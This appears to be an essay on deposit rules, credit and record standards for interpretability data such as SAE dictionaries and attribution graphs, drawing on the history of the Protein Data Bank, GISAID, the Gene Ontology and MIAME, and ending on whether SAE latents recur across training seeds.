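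Uploading a dictionary is already easy. The Gemma 2 dictionary that contains the "dashboard" latent has 131,072 latents, each with an encoder direction and a decoder direction that are 3,584 numbers long. That comes to about 940 million numbers, or 3.8 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Most of the effort goes into describing the dictionary and preparing examples for each latent.

Activations are much bigger. A billion tokens' worth from just one layer of the same model would take up about 7 terabytes, even at two bytes per number. Researchers would probably resist a rule that required them to deposit activations, as electron microscopists have mostly declined to share raw images. But anyone can recompute an open-weight model's activations from a record of the text and settings, which isn't possible with microscope images.

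Interpretability's strongest incentive for depositing data is that researchers can see others use it. Crystallographers could see early on that other laboratories wanted their structures, and by 2019 people were downloading files from the Protein Data Bank 900 million times a year. Google DeepMind could likewise see its Gemma Scope transcoders used in circuit-tracer within a year of releasing them. Researchers who put a dictionary on Neuronpedia also get a page for every latent and a set of tools they would otherwise have to build. These rewards probably explain how the site accumulated tens of millions of latents without any rule requiring researchers to deposit them.

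But visible use mainly rewards people for sharing what others want to look at. Hardly anyone browses training settings or asks for the prompts that failed. Voluntary deposit has therefore produced many dictionaries with incomplete records, and a rule could do the most good by requiring depositors to complete them.

### What should a deposit rule demand?

The crystallographers' policy required more data for more detailed claims. If a paper described only the path of a protein's chain, the position of one carbon atom per amino acid was enough, but a paper that discussed atomic details needed the full coordinates. A conference or funder could apply the same principle to interpretability, so that a stronger claim requires everything a weaker one does, plus additional data.

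| Claim | What researchers would deposit |
|---|---|
| This dictionary reconstructs the model's activity well | The dictionary's weights, offsets and activation function; the exact model version and layer; the training text, settings and random seed; the text used to measure the error |
| This latent represents a certain concept | Also the passages used to label it, including some that activate it only weakly; the language model and instructions behind any automated explanation |
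| These features are connected on this prompt | Also the prompt, the full attribution graph, the pruning settings and the groupings |
| This circuit causes the behaviour | Also the intervention code, what it held fixed, and the model's outputs before and after |
| The model generally works this way | Also every prompt tried, including those where the explanation failed |

A prompt and a picture are not enough to repeat the test in the Dallas example. A researcher also needs to know which features to change, at which positions in the prompt and by how much, and whether the attention patterns were free to change. Neuronpedia's upload format requires none of these details, although a careful researcher could supply them elsewhere.

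A deposit must include the dictionary's weights even if the training settings are complete, because retraining from a different random start can produce different latents. The settings are still useful for checking whether a result depends on one particular dictionary.

Interpretability should not copy the crystallographers' exemption for papers that only describe methods. Many interpretability papers introduce a new kind of SAE or transcoder and train several dictionaries to demonstrate it. An exemption would excuse some of the field's largest sources of dictionaries from depositing them, and readers could not check whether the new method beats the old one.

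The field also should not wait two decades for the evidence, as crystallographers did. According to the 1998 letter, a structure cannot be truly validated without the structure factors, yet most journals had at first required only the coordinates. A labelled circuit diagram, like a set of coordinates, is the researchers' interpretation. Others need the weights and the intervention code to test it, and a new rule could require both from the beginning.

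Someone also has to check that the deposit exists. In 1998 some journals with a deposit rule still did not check, so the union proposed that journals withhold final acceptance until authors had supplied the archive's entry codes. An interpretability archive could go further with little effort. Before issuing an identifier, its software could load a new dictionary, run it on the stated text and compare the reconstruction error with the figure in the paper. The identifier would have to refer to a copy that the depositor could not later replace or delete, which an ordinary Hugging Face repository does not guarantee. Reviewers could have private access, as they do at NAR.

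### What would the rule miss?

The largest gap would be work on closed models. A company could deposit a dictionary for such a model, but outsiders couldn't run it without the model, and the company might avoid the rule by publishing on its own website instead. The union had a similar worry about industrial crystallographers in 1998. If stricter terms led them to stop publishing, or to choose journals without a deposit rule, "then everyone is the loser". For closed models, a conference might have to accept the prompts, graphs and intervention results without being able to check them.

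A rule tied to publication would also miss most failures. Researchers train dictionaries that turn out badly and make graphs with too many error nodes to interpret, and they publish few of these. If only the successes reach the archive, users will overestimate how well the methods work. A funder can correct this more easily than a conference, because it can ask for a list of everything a grant produced, including abandoned work.

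That leaves forum posts and preprints by people with no grant and no plan to submit to a conference. GenBank's indexers handled a similar problem by reading the literature and adding what they found. A language model could now do much of the searching, but it could not recover weights the researchers never uploaded. Someone would have to write to them and ask, as Koetzle did in the 1970s. Interpretability is probably still small enough to make this worth trying.

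## Who gets credit for shared data and for curating it?

A deposit rule can get a dictionary into an archive, but it gives nobody a reason to correct its labels two years later. Universities hire and promote scientists largely on their papers and how often other papers cite them. A common measure is the *h-index*. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. A correction to an old database entry usually can't become a paper, so it adds nothing to the curator's h-index.

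### Why citing a database often credits nobody

Researchers could give credit for shared data by citing it, but citing a database entry doesn't raise anyone's h-index unless the entry has an accompanying document with a title and authors. Google Scholar and similar services look for such a document, as Buneman, Christie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Why data citation isn't working, and what to do about it*.

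Their example is the Guide to Pharmacology, a database of drug targets that they help to run. About 1,000 researchers have contributed to it. Every two years the curators publish a summary in eight sections, each of which can get 1,000 citations or more, but only the curators are listed as authors. The summary cites only about a tenth of the database's 34,000 references, so most of the papers behind the database get no citation from it.

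Buneman and colleagues wrote software that turns parts of the database into short publications, each naming its contributors, for a journal created to hold them. The hard part was deciding how many to make, because one publication for the whole database would credit people for work they didn't do, and hundreds of tiny ones would look like padding.

Most databases rely on a simpler source of credit, the annual database issue of *Nucleic Acids Research*. *The 2026 Nucleic Acids Research database issue* (Rigden and Fernández, 2025) reports 182 papers, of which 84 describe new databases and 86 update databases that had appeared there before. So people who maintain a database can publish a proper paper about it. But the journal accepts an update at most every two years, and the authors are typically the curators or organisers rather than everyone who contributed.

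Some evidence suggests that database papers change curators' behaviour. *APICURON* (Hatos, Quaglia and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which volunteer curators' motivation rose just before a database paper and fell just after it. This suggests that credit from a paper motivates curators only briefly, while a database needs steady attention. Publishing a paper also doesn't ensure that a database stays online. The journal's editors removed 319 dead addresses from its online list in one year, after which the list stood at 2,173 databases.

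### Does sharing data bring more citations?

Researchers who share their data might be rewarded with extra citations to the original paper. *Sharing Detailed Research Data Is Associated with Increased Citation Rate* (Piwowar, Day and Fridsma, 2007) looked at 85 cancer trials that had measured gene activity. Those with public data had 69 per cent more citations, after adjustment for the journal, the date and the authors' country.

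That figure was probably much too high. Piwowar and Vision (2013), in *Data reuse and the open data citation advantage*, repeated the analysis on 10,555 papers with many more adjustments and found an advantage of 9 per cent. In 308 papers similar to the original trials, the old method gave 47 per cent. When they also adjusted for the number of authors and the last author's citation record, the estimate fell to 18 per cent, and the margin of error included zero. Some of the difference seems to have arisen because well-known groups both shared more data and attracted more citations.

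Colavizza, Cadwallader and colleagues (2024), in *An analysis of the effects of sharing research data, code, and preprints*, found an even smaller citation advantage, 4.3 per cent, for putting data in a repository. Their sample was about 122,000 papers, mostly from one publisher, PLOS. Sharing code had no significant effect, and posting a preprint was associated with 20.2 per cent more citations.

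The largest study, *Does interdisciplinary breadth shape research data sharing and citation impact?* (Xu and Chen, 2026), covers 566,188 articles and finds that those sharing data have a citation advantage of 9.8 per cent overall and 19 per cent in biology. The biology figure deserves less weight than the sample size suggests. Xu and Chen's list of repositories includes Hugging Face but neither GenBank nor the Protein Data Bank, and they found signs of sharing in only 1.9 per cent of biology articles, so they probably misclassified many biologists who deposited data as not having shared it.

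Sharing data seems likely to bring a paper between 4 and 10 per cent more citations, though researchers may simply be more willing to share the data behind their best work. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of this literature, also finds the evidence for some effect convincing but the mechanism unclear. None of these studies tests whether the prospect of citations makes anyone share data. The median paper in Piwowar and Vision's sample had 16 citations, so a 9 per cent increase would add about one and a half. They could find public data for only a quarter of the papers.

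Citation counts also miss a lot of reuse. Piwowar and Vision found more than 9,000 mentions of dataset accession numbers in papers by people other than the depositors. A paper that gives only the accession number may add nothing to the depositor's citation count. They estimate that 100 deposited datasets led to more than 150 papers by others within five years. An archive that reported these mentions to depositors would give them better evidence of their influence than an extra citation or two.

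### Credit for a single result or a single edit

Many results never reach a paper. Raciti, Yook and colleagues (2018), in *Micropublication*, searched 16,500 papers on the worm *C. elegans* and found the word "unpublished" in 34 per cent of them. Their remedy is a journal, *microPublication Biology*, that publishes one result at a time. The author fills in a form, choosing terms from fixed lists, and marks the result as a new finding, a successful or failed replication, a negative result, or a method. An expert then reviews the report. If the journal accepts it, the report gets a permanent identifier that others can cite, and the data go into the worm's database, WormBase. According to *WormBase 2017*, curators had previously filed such submissions as "Personal Communications", which brought no trackable credit.

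Researchers have taken this up slowly. *PomBase*, a paper from the database for fission yeast, counts 6 reports on that species in 2021 and 11 in most of 2023. *PomBase in 2026* counts 53 in total by December 2025. By the time of the earlier count, 440 authors had already curated 1,124 papers for the same database, though this earned them no new publication. The comparison isn't quite fair, because annotating a finished paper is less work than writing up and defending a new result, but asking authors directly still seems to have achieved more than offering them something to cite.

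Effort may be as much of an obstacle as lack of credit. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, part of a Springer Nature survey, covers 1,489 researchers who had null results and thought it important to share them but had not tried to. Twenty per cent said publishing them was too time-consuming, and 13 per cent feared it would harm their careers, for example by lowering their h-index.

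APICURON gives credit for even smaller contributions, down to a single edit. It records what a curator changed, in which entry and when, and links the change to the curator's ORCID, a permanent identifier for researchers. Each database decides how many points an action earns. DisProt, which covers proteins that lack a fixed shape, awards 50 points for adding a paper that was not yet in the database and 20 for checking a colleague's evidence. Invalidating a wrong entry also earns 20, as much as creating a protein's first entry. Curators also earn badges, from "Newbie curator" at 10 actions to "Curator ace" at 5,000.

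Awarding as many points for a removal as for an addition is a good idea, but each database has to choose to do it. The *DOME Registry*, which records how biologists use machine learning, had so far used APICURON to credit only one activity, "annotation submitted". Hatos and colleagues do not report testing whether the points led curators to do more or better work. They hope that curators will list their achievements on their CVs and that employers will notice. In a survey they cite, most curators either did not know that curation was a career or did not see it as the main part of their job. A leaderboard can do little to change that unless employers hire and promote people for curating.

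### What GISAID promised depositors

All of these remedies leave the data free for anyone to use. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, gives depositors more protection. From December 2006 to May 2008, its founders worked out the terms with health authorities, influenza researchers and companies, according to GISAID's *Database Access Agreement*.

Users of GISAID's influenza database must identify themselves before they get access. Under the version of the agreement published in GISAID (2011), they must also name both the laboratory that obtained the sample and the one that sequenced it, and make "best efforts to collaborate" with the laboratory that obtained it. They may not pass the data to anyone who hasn't accepted the agreement. Depositors keep whatever rights they had.

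These terms address the fear among Dayhoff's contributors that someone better equipped would analyse their data first. A public laboratory might sequence a virus in days but lack the staff to study it, and GenBank would let a richer group use the sequence without identifying itself. GISAID held more than 700,000 coronavirus genomes from over 160 countries when Science published *Critics decry access, transparency issues with key trove of coronavirus sequences*, and it has since passed 17 million. The terms are the most obvious reason why so many laboratories preferred GISAID when they could have used GenBank alone, although in a pandemic they would have filled any archive they respected.

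The agreement also gives GISAID a great deal of power. GISAID can suspend access without notice, or end it for "any or no reason" with 30 days' warning. Hinrichs, a researcher who builds family trees of the coronavirus, told Science that she had lost access to two convenient data files and had to download sequences 10,000 at a time. A dozen scientists complained to the magazine about their dealings with GISAID. Later GISAID suspended the researchers who wrote a report based on disputed data. Its spokesperson told Science Chronicle (2025) that the researchers had known publication would break the agreement.

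The latest dispute is about the data feeds that outside groups use to run public websites tracking variants. GISAID's *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026) explains why GISAID ended four of these feeds. GISAID accuses one user of sharing a password and another of letting anonymous visitors download details of all 17 million viruses. If the accusations are true, both users broke promises that depositors had relied on.

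GISAID's reason for ending the feed to Nextstrain, a project that maps how viruses evolve, is much weaker. GISAID says that hardly anyone was downloading the regional data packages Nextstrain made. Bedford and Neher (2026), in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds*, reply that the packages were only a by-product, made so that others could reproduce their work despite the ban on redistributing data. GISAID also says that it offered to produce the data for Nextstrain's trees itself and that Nextstrain never followed up.

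By February 2026 the feed had not been updated since 1 October 2025. Bedford and Neher had suspended their GISAID analyses indefinitely and were instead publishing weekly analyses of data from GenBank and its partners. Members of three other affected projects joined them in a response.

Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, partly because GISAID writes the rules and investigates breaches, and its own Compliance Board hears appeals. An archive could require users to acknowledge depositors without deciding who may see the data, and interpretability archives should do this. A duty to collaborate with depositors would be especially harmful, because a team that suspects a published circuit is wrong would have to try to involve the people who published it.

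### Who gets named on Neuronpedia?

Neuronpedia credits each release of dictionaries, but inconsistently. It lists David Chanin and Joseph Bloom by name, but credits Gemma Scope to a team at Google DeepMind and Qwen Scope only to "Alibaba". The site's suggested citation for itself names only Johnny Lin. A paper that used one of Chanin's dictionaries and cited only the site would therefore credit Lin, not Chanin, much as citations to the Guide to Pharmacology's summary credit its curators. A separate citation for each release, with a permanent identifier and the names of the people who trained the dictionary, would fix this with little effort.

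Explanations written by an AI have clearer labels. On one page for a latent in Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia lists the method, the language model that wrote the explanation (GPT-4o mini) and the words "Triggered by @bot". These labels show that no person has vouched for the explanation. If someone later checks it, the page should name that person as the checker, separately from the model.

People can correct a label on Neuronpedia by writing a rival explanation or voting, but neither is likely to help them get a job. Neuronpedia could log such work as APICURON does, though it would have to choose more carefully which work earns points. DisProt can reward additions because each one takes a person some effort, but a language model can write thousands of labels overnight, so points for new labels would mean little. Points for testing a label and reporting the result, even when the label is right,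 would be harder to earn by volume alone, at least if someone reviewed a sample of the tests.

Failed replications appear in the least formal venues. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) shows that many useful checks exist only as comments on LessWrong or threads on X. In one, a researcher applied a stricter test to a well-known GPT-2 Small circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence, and found that the circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The retest exists only as a comment, so the researcher has no paper for others to cite, unlike the people who found the circuit. A short reviewed report in the style of *microPublication Biology*, linked from the circuit's record, would suit this kind of result.

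### Would people review for a portfolio?

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where interpretability researchers would build portfolios. The proposal is mainly about auditing, but it depends on volunteers, and they accept that "cleaning work" currently brings little prestige. A reviewer's profile would list their reviews, as a programmer's GitHub page lists code. It would also show replications, negative results and small corrections to other people's work, so a researcher could get credit for part of a project.

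They admit that the platform depends on active users, "which we have not gathered yet", and suggest surveys and workshops as a next step. Neuronpedia's old game gives some reason for optimism, since players competing on its leaderboards wrote thousands of explanations. But labeling a neuron is quick and fun, while rerunning someone else's experiment can take weeks, and there is no good evidence from biology that badges get people to do work like that.

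Lan and colleagues say that a portfolio could serve as a CV if it becomes an accepted standard. Gaining that acceptance is the difficult part, but it is easier in a field as small as interpretability. If a few laboratories and fellowship programmes asked applicants for a replication or a careful review, portfolios would matter almost at once, even before universities changed how they promote people.

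Anonymity is a harder problem. The platform would allow anonymous reviews, but public profiles would show only signed ones. A junior researcher who finds a serious mistake in a possible employer's work would have to choose between credit and safety. Profiles could easily fill up with polite reviews, while the most useful ones brought reviewers no credit. An editor who knew the reviewers' identities could confirm to an employer that someone had written good anonymous reviews without revealing which ones.

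## What standards let separate records be combined?

Lan and colleagues report that two peer-reviewed studies of the same behaviour in a neural network reached contradictory conclusions about how it worked. A third study later found that both were partly correct, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. To combine results, researchers need to be able to tell whether two records describe the same thing, open both with the same software, search both with the same terms and see how each result was produced. Biologists have developed a separate standard for each of these needs.

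### Identifiers that survive corrections

The Protein Data Bank never changes an entry's accession number, even when it corrects the entry. Feng, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*, explain that the archive has numbered the versions of each entry since 2017. A change to the atoms' positions, the protein's sequence or the chemical description raises the major version number, and any other change raises the minor one. Someone who used version 3 of the haemoglobin entry can see from the current number, 4.3, that the entry has changed substantially. The archive keeps the latest file from every major version, and each file lists its own revisions.

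The archive is running out of four-character codes and will stop issuing them in July 2027. New codes will have twelve characters, such as pdb_1000axyz. Old entries already have a longer form, so 4HHB is also pdb_00004hhb. The prefix makes it easier for software to find mentions of an entry in papers.

Adding a few characters to the archive's identifiers has taken a lot of work because journals, programs and other databases all rely on the old ones. The staff have built a parallel copy of the archive with the new identifiers, run webinars, and contacted the editors of the 25 journals that publish the most structures. Choosing longer identifiers at the start would have taken much less work.

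### The file format that crystallographers resisted

The Protein Data Bank's original file format dates from the 1970s and imitates an 80-column punched card. Each atom gets one line, with fixed columns for each piece of information. The atom's number has five columns, so a file can hold at most 99,999 atoms. The label for each chain of the molecule has one column, so a file can hold at most 62 chains, using 26 capital letters, 26 small letters and 10 digits. These limits were high enough for myoglobin but too low for a ribosome, the large molecular machine that makes proteins.

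In 1990 the International Union of Crystallography set up a working group to design a replacement, mmCIF, and a committee approved it in 1997. *PDBx/mmCIF Ecosystem* (Westbrook, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Every value in an mmCIF file has a name defined in a public dictionary. For each name, the dictionary gives the value's type, its allowed range, any fixed list of allowed words, and its links to other values. If an atom belongs to a certain chain, for example, the file must also describe that chain. A program can check all of this. The dictionary's editors can add names for new experimental methods without changing the existing ones.

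Crystallographers pushed back strongly against mmCIF, according to Berman and colleagues. The old format was simple and human-readable, and hundreds of programs used it. The archive's new managers adopted mmCIF in 1999, but developers of crystallography software did not agree to support it until 2011. It became the archive's master format in 2014 and has been required for depositing X-ray structures since 2019, 22 years after the committee approved it.

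Most crystallographers had little reason to switch sooner. By 2022 only about 1.5 per cent of entries could not fit the old format, although these were some of the most interesting structures in the archive. The protein shell of HIV would have needed 25 files in that format, each with its own accession number. The developers' agreement was probably decisive, because once the usual programs could write mmCIF, their users hardly had to think about the change. Developers still sit on the group that helps govern the dictionary, which is updated once or twice a month.

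### A shared vocabulary for genes

In the 1990s, the databases for flies, worms and mice used different terms to describe genes. A search for genes involved in "translation" could miss those that a curator had filed under "protein synthesis", another name for the same process. Adams recounts in *Your Database Is Talking; Is Anybody Listening?* how the fly geneticist Michael Ashburner argued for a common language. This led to the Gene Ontology in 1998. An *ontology* is a controlled vocabulary whose terms have definitions and stated relations to each other.

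The Gene Ontology has three branches. *Molecular function* covers what a protein or other gene product does by itself, *cellular component* covers where it does this, and *biological process* covers the larger task it contributes to. For haemoglobin, the function is carrying oxygen, the component is the haemoglobin complex, and the process is oxygen transport. Because the branches are separate, curators can record one of these facts without knowing the other two.

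*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms, each with a permanent number. Links such as "is a" and "part of" join the terms into a graph. A term can have several broader parents, but in the basic edition no chain of links leads back to its starting point.

Annotations pass up this graph. Suppose a curator annotates a protein with "DNA-binding transcription factor activity". That term "is a" kind of "transcription regulator activity", so the protein also counts as a transcription regulator. A search for the broader term will find it, even if no curator applied that term to it. Negative findings pass down the graph, as Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations* explains. A protein shown not to have a broad activity can't have any of the narrower ones either.

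Annotations can't safely pass up every kind of link. For example, a nucleus has chromosomes as parts, but a protein found in the nucleus need not be in a chromosome. Alliance of Genome Resources' *Relations* therefore distinguishes a basic edition of the ontology, in which annotations can safely pass up the links, from fuller editions that include more kinds of link.

The Gene Ontology's editors added 768 terms and retired 4,173 over three years. Some retirements correct scientific mistakes. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2023* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2023) describes how the editors removed seven terms mentioning interleukin-14 after researchers found that they had misread the gene behind it. Other retirements improve the vocabulary but take a lot of work. When the editors replaced a group of vague terms about proteins that bind histones (the spools that DNA winds around),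 curators reviewed more than 2,000 annotations by hand. An analysis can give different results with different releases, so the editors ask users to cite the release they used.

### The checklist for microarrays

A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. The results depend heavily on how researchers prepare the samples and process the measurements, and by the early 2000s many scientists doubted they could compare studies. A society of microarray researchers responded in 2001 with the *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment*, or MIAME. It lists what authors need to provide for others to interpret an experiment unambiguously, including the raw data, a description of the samples and the processing steps.

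MIAME spread quickly. In 2002, *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* agreed to require it, according to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*. Brazma (2009) notes in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* that by then most scientific journals had adopted it and the main archives supported it.

That same year, researchers published a test of how well this was working. Two teams of analysts independently tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 microarray articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two in principle and six partially or with some discrepancies, and could not reproduce the other ten.

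The main reason for failure was that the data were unavailable. Someone needed to check that authors had provided them. A better checklist would not have helped, because the data were already on MIAME's checklist. Some journals had been lenient from the start. *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data* (Oliver, 2003) announced that the journal *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would make MIAME mandatory but be "less strict" about putting data in a central archive.

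Most of the discrepancies, by contrast, came from incomplete descriptions of the data or of how the authors had processed them. A longer checklist might have helped, but it is hard to describe every processing step in words. Authors could have avoided much of the problem by sharing the code they ran.

### What interpretability has so far

Neuronpedia's addresses for latents are a good start on identifiers, but they lack a version number, and people sometimes shorten them. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, refers to "21-gemmascope-transcoder-16k:5943", which omits the model, Gemma 2 2B. A reader of the newsletter can infer the model from context, but software that searches thousands of papers might not.

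Neuronpedia publishes a *schema* for attribution graphs, which formally describes the fields in a file. Lin based it on Anthropic's own format, and a validator on the site points out errors and missing fields. Researchers at Goodfire and EleutherAI have used the schema to upload graphs of two quite different models, which anyone can now explore with the same tools. The schema has a version number, 1.0.0. It is mostly a format standard and a weak reporting standard, since a graph can pass validation without naming its transcoders.

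Dictionaries get their format largely from SAELens, which stores a settings file with each one. The file can include the model's name, where in the model the dictionary reads activations, the dictionary's size, and whether the software should rescale the activations first. The rescaling setting is easy to overlook, but a dictionary that expects rescaled activations will give wrong values if they aren't rescaled.

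Even "the output of the MLP in layer 9" can be ambiguous. Gemma 2 has a normalisation step after each MLP, and GPT-2 doesn't, so in Gemma 2 the phrase could mean the activity before or after that step. Neuronpedia's interp-engine, a program for running models and reading or changing their activity, addresses this by naming 34 standard places, or *hook points*, using the same names for every model it supports, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that checking the program's outputs on more than 50 models against other programs revealed several errors in those other programs. A result can therefore depend on the software used, even when the model and dictionary are the same.

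Neuronpedia now runs all its own tools on interp-engine, which gives the names a good chance of spreading. But other groups have different needs. Goodfire, for example, modified an existing program to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, in a single night. Publishing the list of names separately from the software would let such a group adopt the names without the engine. The developers of the main interpretability libraries could govern the list together, much as developers of crystallography software help to govern mmCIF.

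Activations also have no common unit, even in a shared format. Crystallographers measure the positions of atoms in ångströms, which are the same length in every laboratory, but an activation of 5 may be strong for a latent in one dictionary and weak for a latent in another. A comparison therefore needs something like the percentage of each latent's highest recorded value.

Vocabulary is the least developed of these standards. Labels on Neuronpedia are free text, and the two explanations of the "dashboard" latent show how much the wording can vary. The difference matters more in Lin's example of a Gemma 2 2B latent that is active just before the number 8. An older labelling method produced the label "citation numbers", while a newer one produced "say 8". The first label describes the text that activates the latent, and the second describes what the model is about to output.

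Interpretability could borrow the idea of branches to keep these apart, with one branch for what activates a latent and another for its effect on the output. Broader terms would also be useful, so that a search for latents about US states found one that is active on "Texas". They would need careful wording, because a latent that is active only on Texas does not detect US states in general, whereas a protein with a specific activity also has the general one. The same terms would be useful across models only if similar latents recur in them, which is uncertain.

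### A record for one latent

The table below is a draft record for the "dashboard" latent in Gemma 2 9B. A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. The *tokenizer* is the program that divides text into tokens, and the *residual stream* is the running total of activity to which each layer adds its output.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Accession number | lat_00000001, version 1.0 (an invented example) |
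| Model | gemma-2-9b-it, with a hash of the exact weights |
| Tokenizer | Its version, and whether a start-of-text token comes first |
| Place in the model | Residual stream after layer 9, counting from zero |
| Dictionary | 9-gemmascope-res-131k, with a version number and a hash of the weights |
| Encoder | Activation function, thresholds and any rescaling |
| Training of the dictionary | Text, settings, random seed and code version |
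| Latent | 20156, counting from zero |
| Software | The program that ran the model, its version and its numerical precision |
| Text sample | 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, with the name and version of the dataset |
| Activity | Active on 0.003% of tokens; highest value; passages with strong, medium and weak activity |
| Effect on output | "Dashboard" 2.17, "DASH" 1.20, with the method of calculation |
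| Label | "dashboard", marked as a claim about what activates the latent |
| Source of the label | Method, code version, language model, date, and the name of any human reviewer |
| Tests | Each intervention, the measure of success, and the result, including failures |
| Links | Graphs and papers that use the latent; possible matches in other dictionaries |
| Credit and licence | The people who trained the dictionary; terms of use |
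| History | Each change and its date; a pointer to any replacement |

The record is long, but much of it is the same for all 131,072 latents in the dictionary, so a researcher would enter those fields once. Software could fill in nearly everything else.

If a record names the model but not the exact weights, someone could easily load the base version of Gemma 2 9B instead of the instruction-tuned one, or a later update under the same name. Even a small change in activations can turn a latent on, as the toy layer with three neurons and five latents shows. On the French contract, the layer's activations were (1.2, 1.6, 1.0), and latent 2 was off. If an update changes them to (1.4, 1.4, 1.0), then latent 2, with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) and offset −0.1, activates at 1.12 − 0.84 − 0.1 = 0.18. The researcher might then report a new finding about latent 2 when only the model had changed.

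A missing dictionary version is worse, because the number 20156 is only a position in a list, and after retraining that position will probably hold something unrelated. Every dictionary of this size has a latent 20156, so the software would load that latent without an error and display "dashboard" above it. All the graphs and papers that refer to the latent by number would also be wrong.

Labels need versions too. Some explanation methods' pages don't link to the exact version of the code. The page for Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* links only to the general code repository, although it mentions changes from May 2025 to what the language model sees and how briefly it should answer. If the code changes again, users may not be able to tell which instructions produced a given label.

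The field for tests should name the measure of success because the choice can reverse a result. Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of a model that flags urgent medical cases. Several components seem important when the auditors measure the probability of "urgent", but some of them have almost no effect, or a negative one, when the auditors compare the model's score for "urgent" with its score for "non urgent".

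Depositors could also include a short test passage and the activation it should produce. Software could run the passage whenever someone loaded the record. A wrong model, tokenizer, hook point or dictionary would nearly always produce a different activation, so the user would discover the error in seconds.

### Can AI agents use the records?

AI agents already do a lot of searching and analysis for researchers, and they need databases that software can query reliably. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes a test of 120 realistic requests for virus sequences from NCBI Virus, a large public collection. Without help, the agents' average accuracy ranged from 16.9 to 91.3 per cent, depending on the system. For one request, the right answer was 266 Ebola sequences, but an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 found 106, then 15, then 5 when given the same request three times.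 An evolutionary tree built from one of the incomplete sets dated the origin of the 2014 outbreak to 1922.

The agents mostly understood the requests, but they struggled because much of the filtering on NCBI Virus works only through its website, so they had to imitate it with several other tools. Luebbert's team wrote a program that does the filtering the same way every time. With it, every agent scored above 90 per cent, and the best scored 99.7 per cent.

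Sonnet 4 was already an old model, and newer agents may soon not need such help. Luebbert still thinks it wasteful for each agent to work out the same retrieval from scratch, and points out that the results would be harder to audit. The Gene Ontology's editors divide the work similarly. They are evaluating an agent that researches and drafts new terms, while conventional software checks that the changes are valid.

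Interpretability has an advantage here, since its databases are recent and its users write code. Neuronpedia's API was already receiving 100,000 requests a day in June 2025, and Lin expects people to use interp-engine through agents. Incomplete records are the greater danger, because an agent that can't tell which dictionary a latent came from may pick the most likely one, while a person may write and ask. If a request leaves out the version, the database should return the list of possible versions instead of silently choosing the latest.

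### Is the field too young to standardise?

Neuronpedia's blog is good evidence for waiting to set standards. Besides natural language autoencoders and attention heads, Neuronpedia announced a tool called Jacobian Lens in July 2026, an improved version in October and another tool, ICA Lens, in November. A standard for SAE latents written in 2025 would not have covered most of these.

Lan and colleagues reply that general methods, such as finding circuits and intervening on a model's activity, are likely to last even as particular techniques are replaced. They also argue that the field will be harder to organise later, once it has more results in more incompatible forms. The history of mmCIF supports the second point. The old format became hard to replace because so many programs used it, and Neuronpedia's formats are starting to gain users in the same way.

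MIAME is a more mixed precedent. When DNA sequencing began to replace microarrays, its developers had to propose a new checklist, but they could reuse the principle, and the original had been useful until then. A standard for SAEs might become obsolete even sooner, which is a good reason to keep it brief.

The objection is strongest against a detailed vocabulary. If interpretability researchers agreed on thousands of terms now, they would probably have to retire most of them later and recheck any labels that had already been reviewed. The Gene Ontology grew term by term, as curators came across findings they couldn't describe. Interpretability researchers could likewise begin with a few broad terms and let people propose more.

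Every kind of record needs identifiers and versions. An attention head or a natural language autoencoder, like a latent, belongs to a particular version of a particular model. The archive could require these fields for every record and keep a separate list of optional fields for each type of object, adding to the lists as new types appear. Recording the version takes little effort when a record is created, and without it, working out years later which weights someone used may be impossible.

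## Are features and circuits stable enough to catalogue?

An accession number can identify exactly which latent a record describes, but someone who trains a second SAE on the same model may not find that latent. This is the most serious problem with comparing interpretability to structural biology.

### How many latents recur?

An SAE starts out as random numbers set by a *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and counted the latents the SAEs shared.

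An SAE's latents are in no particular order, so latent 500 in one SAE might correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent a unique partner in the other SAE and maximizes the total similarity. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two latents' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They ran the pairing once on the encoder directions, which determine what activates each latent, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

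Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent, or about 39,000, which left about 92,000 in each with no close counterpart in the other. A catalogue that merged the two Llama SAEs would have about 223,000 entries, fewer than one in five of which would be found in both.

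Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents found in just one of them. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, though longer training increased the overlap.

The latents that did not recur were not obviously junk. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active, but its closest match in the other SAE had an average cosine similarity to it of about 0.10 and an unrelated explanation. A curator who saw only this latent's page would have no reason to suspect that it had failed to recur.

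### Do the unstable latents matter?

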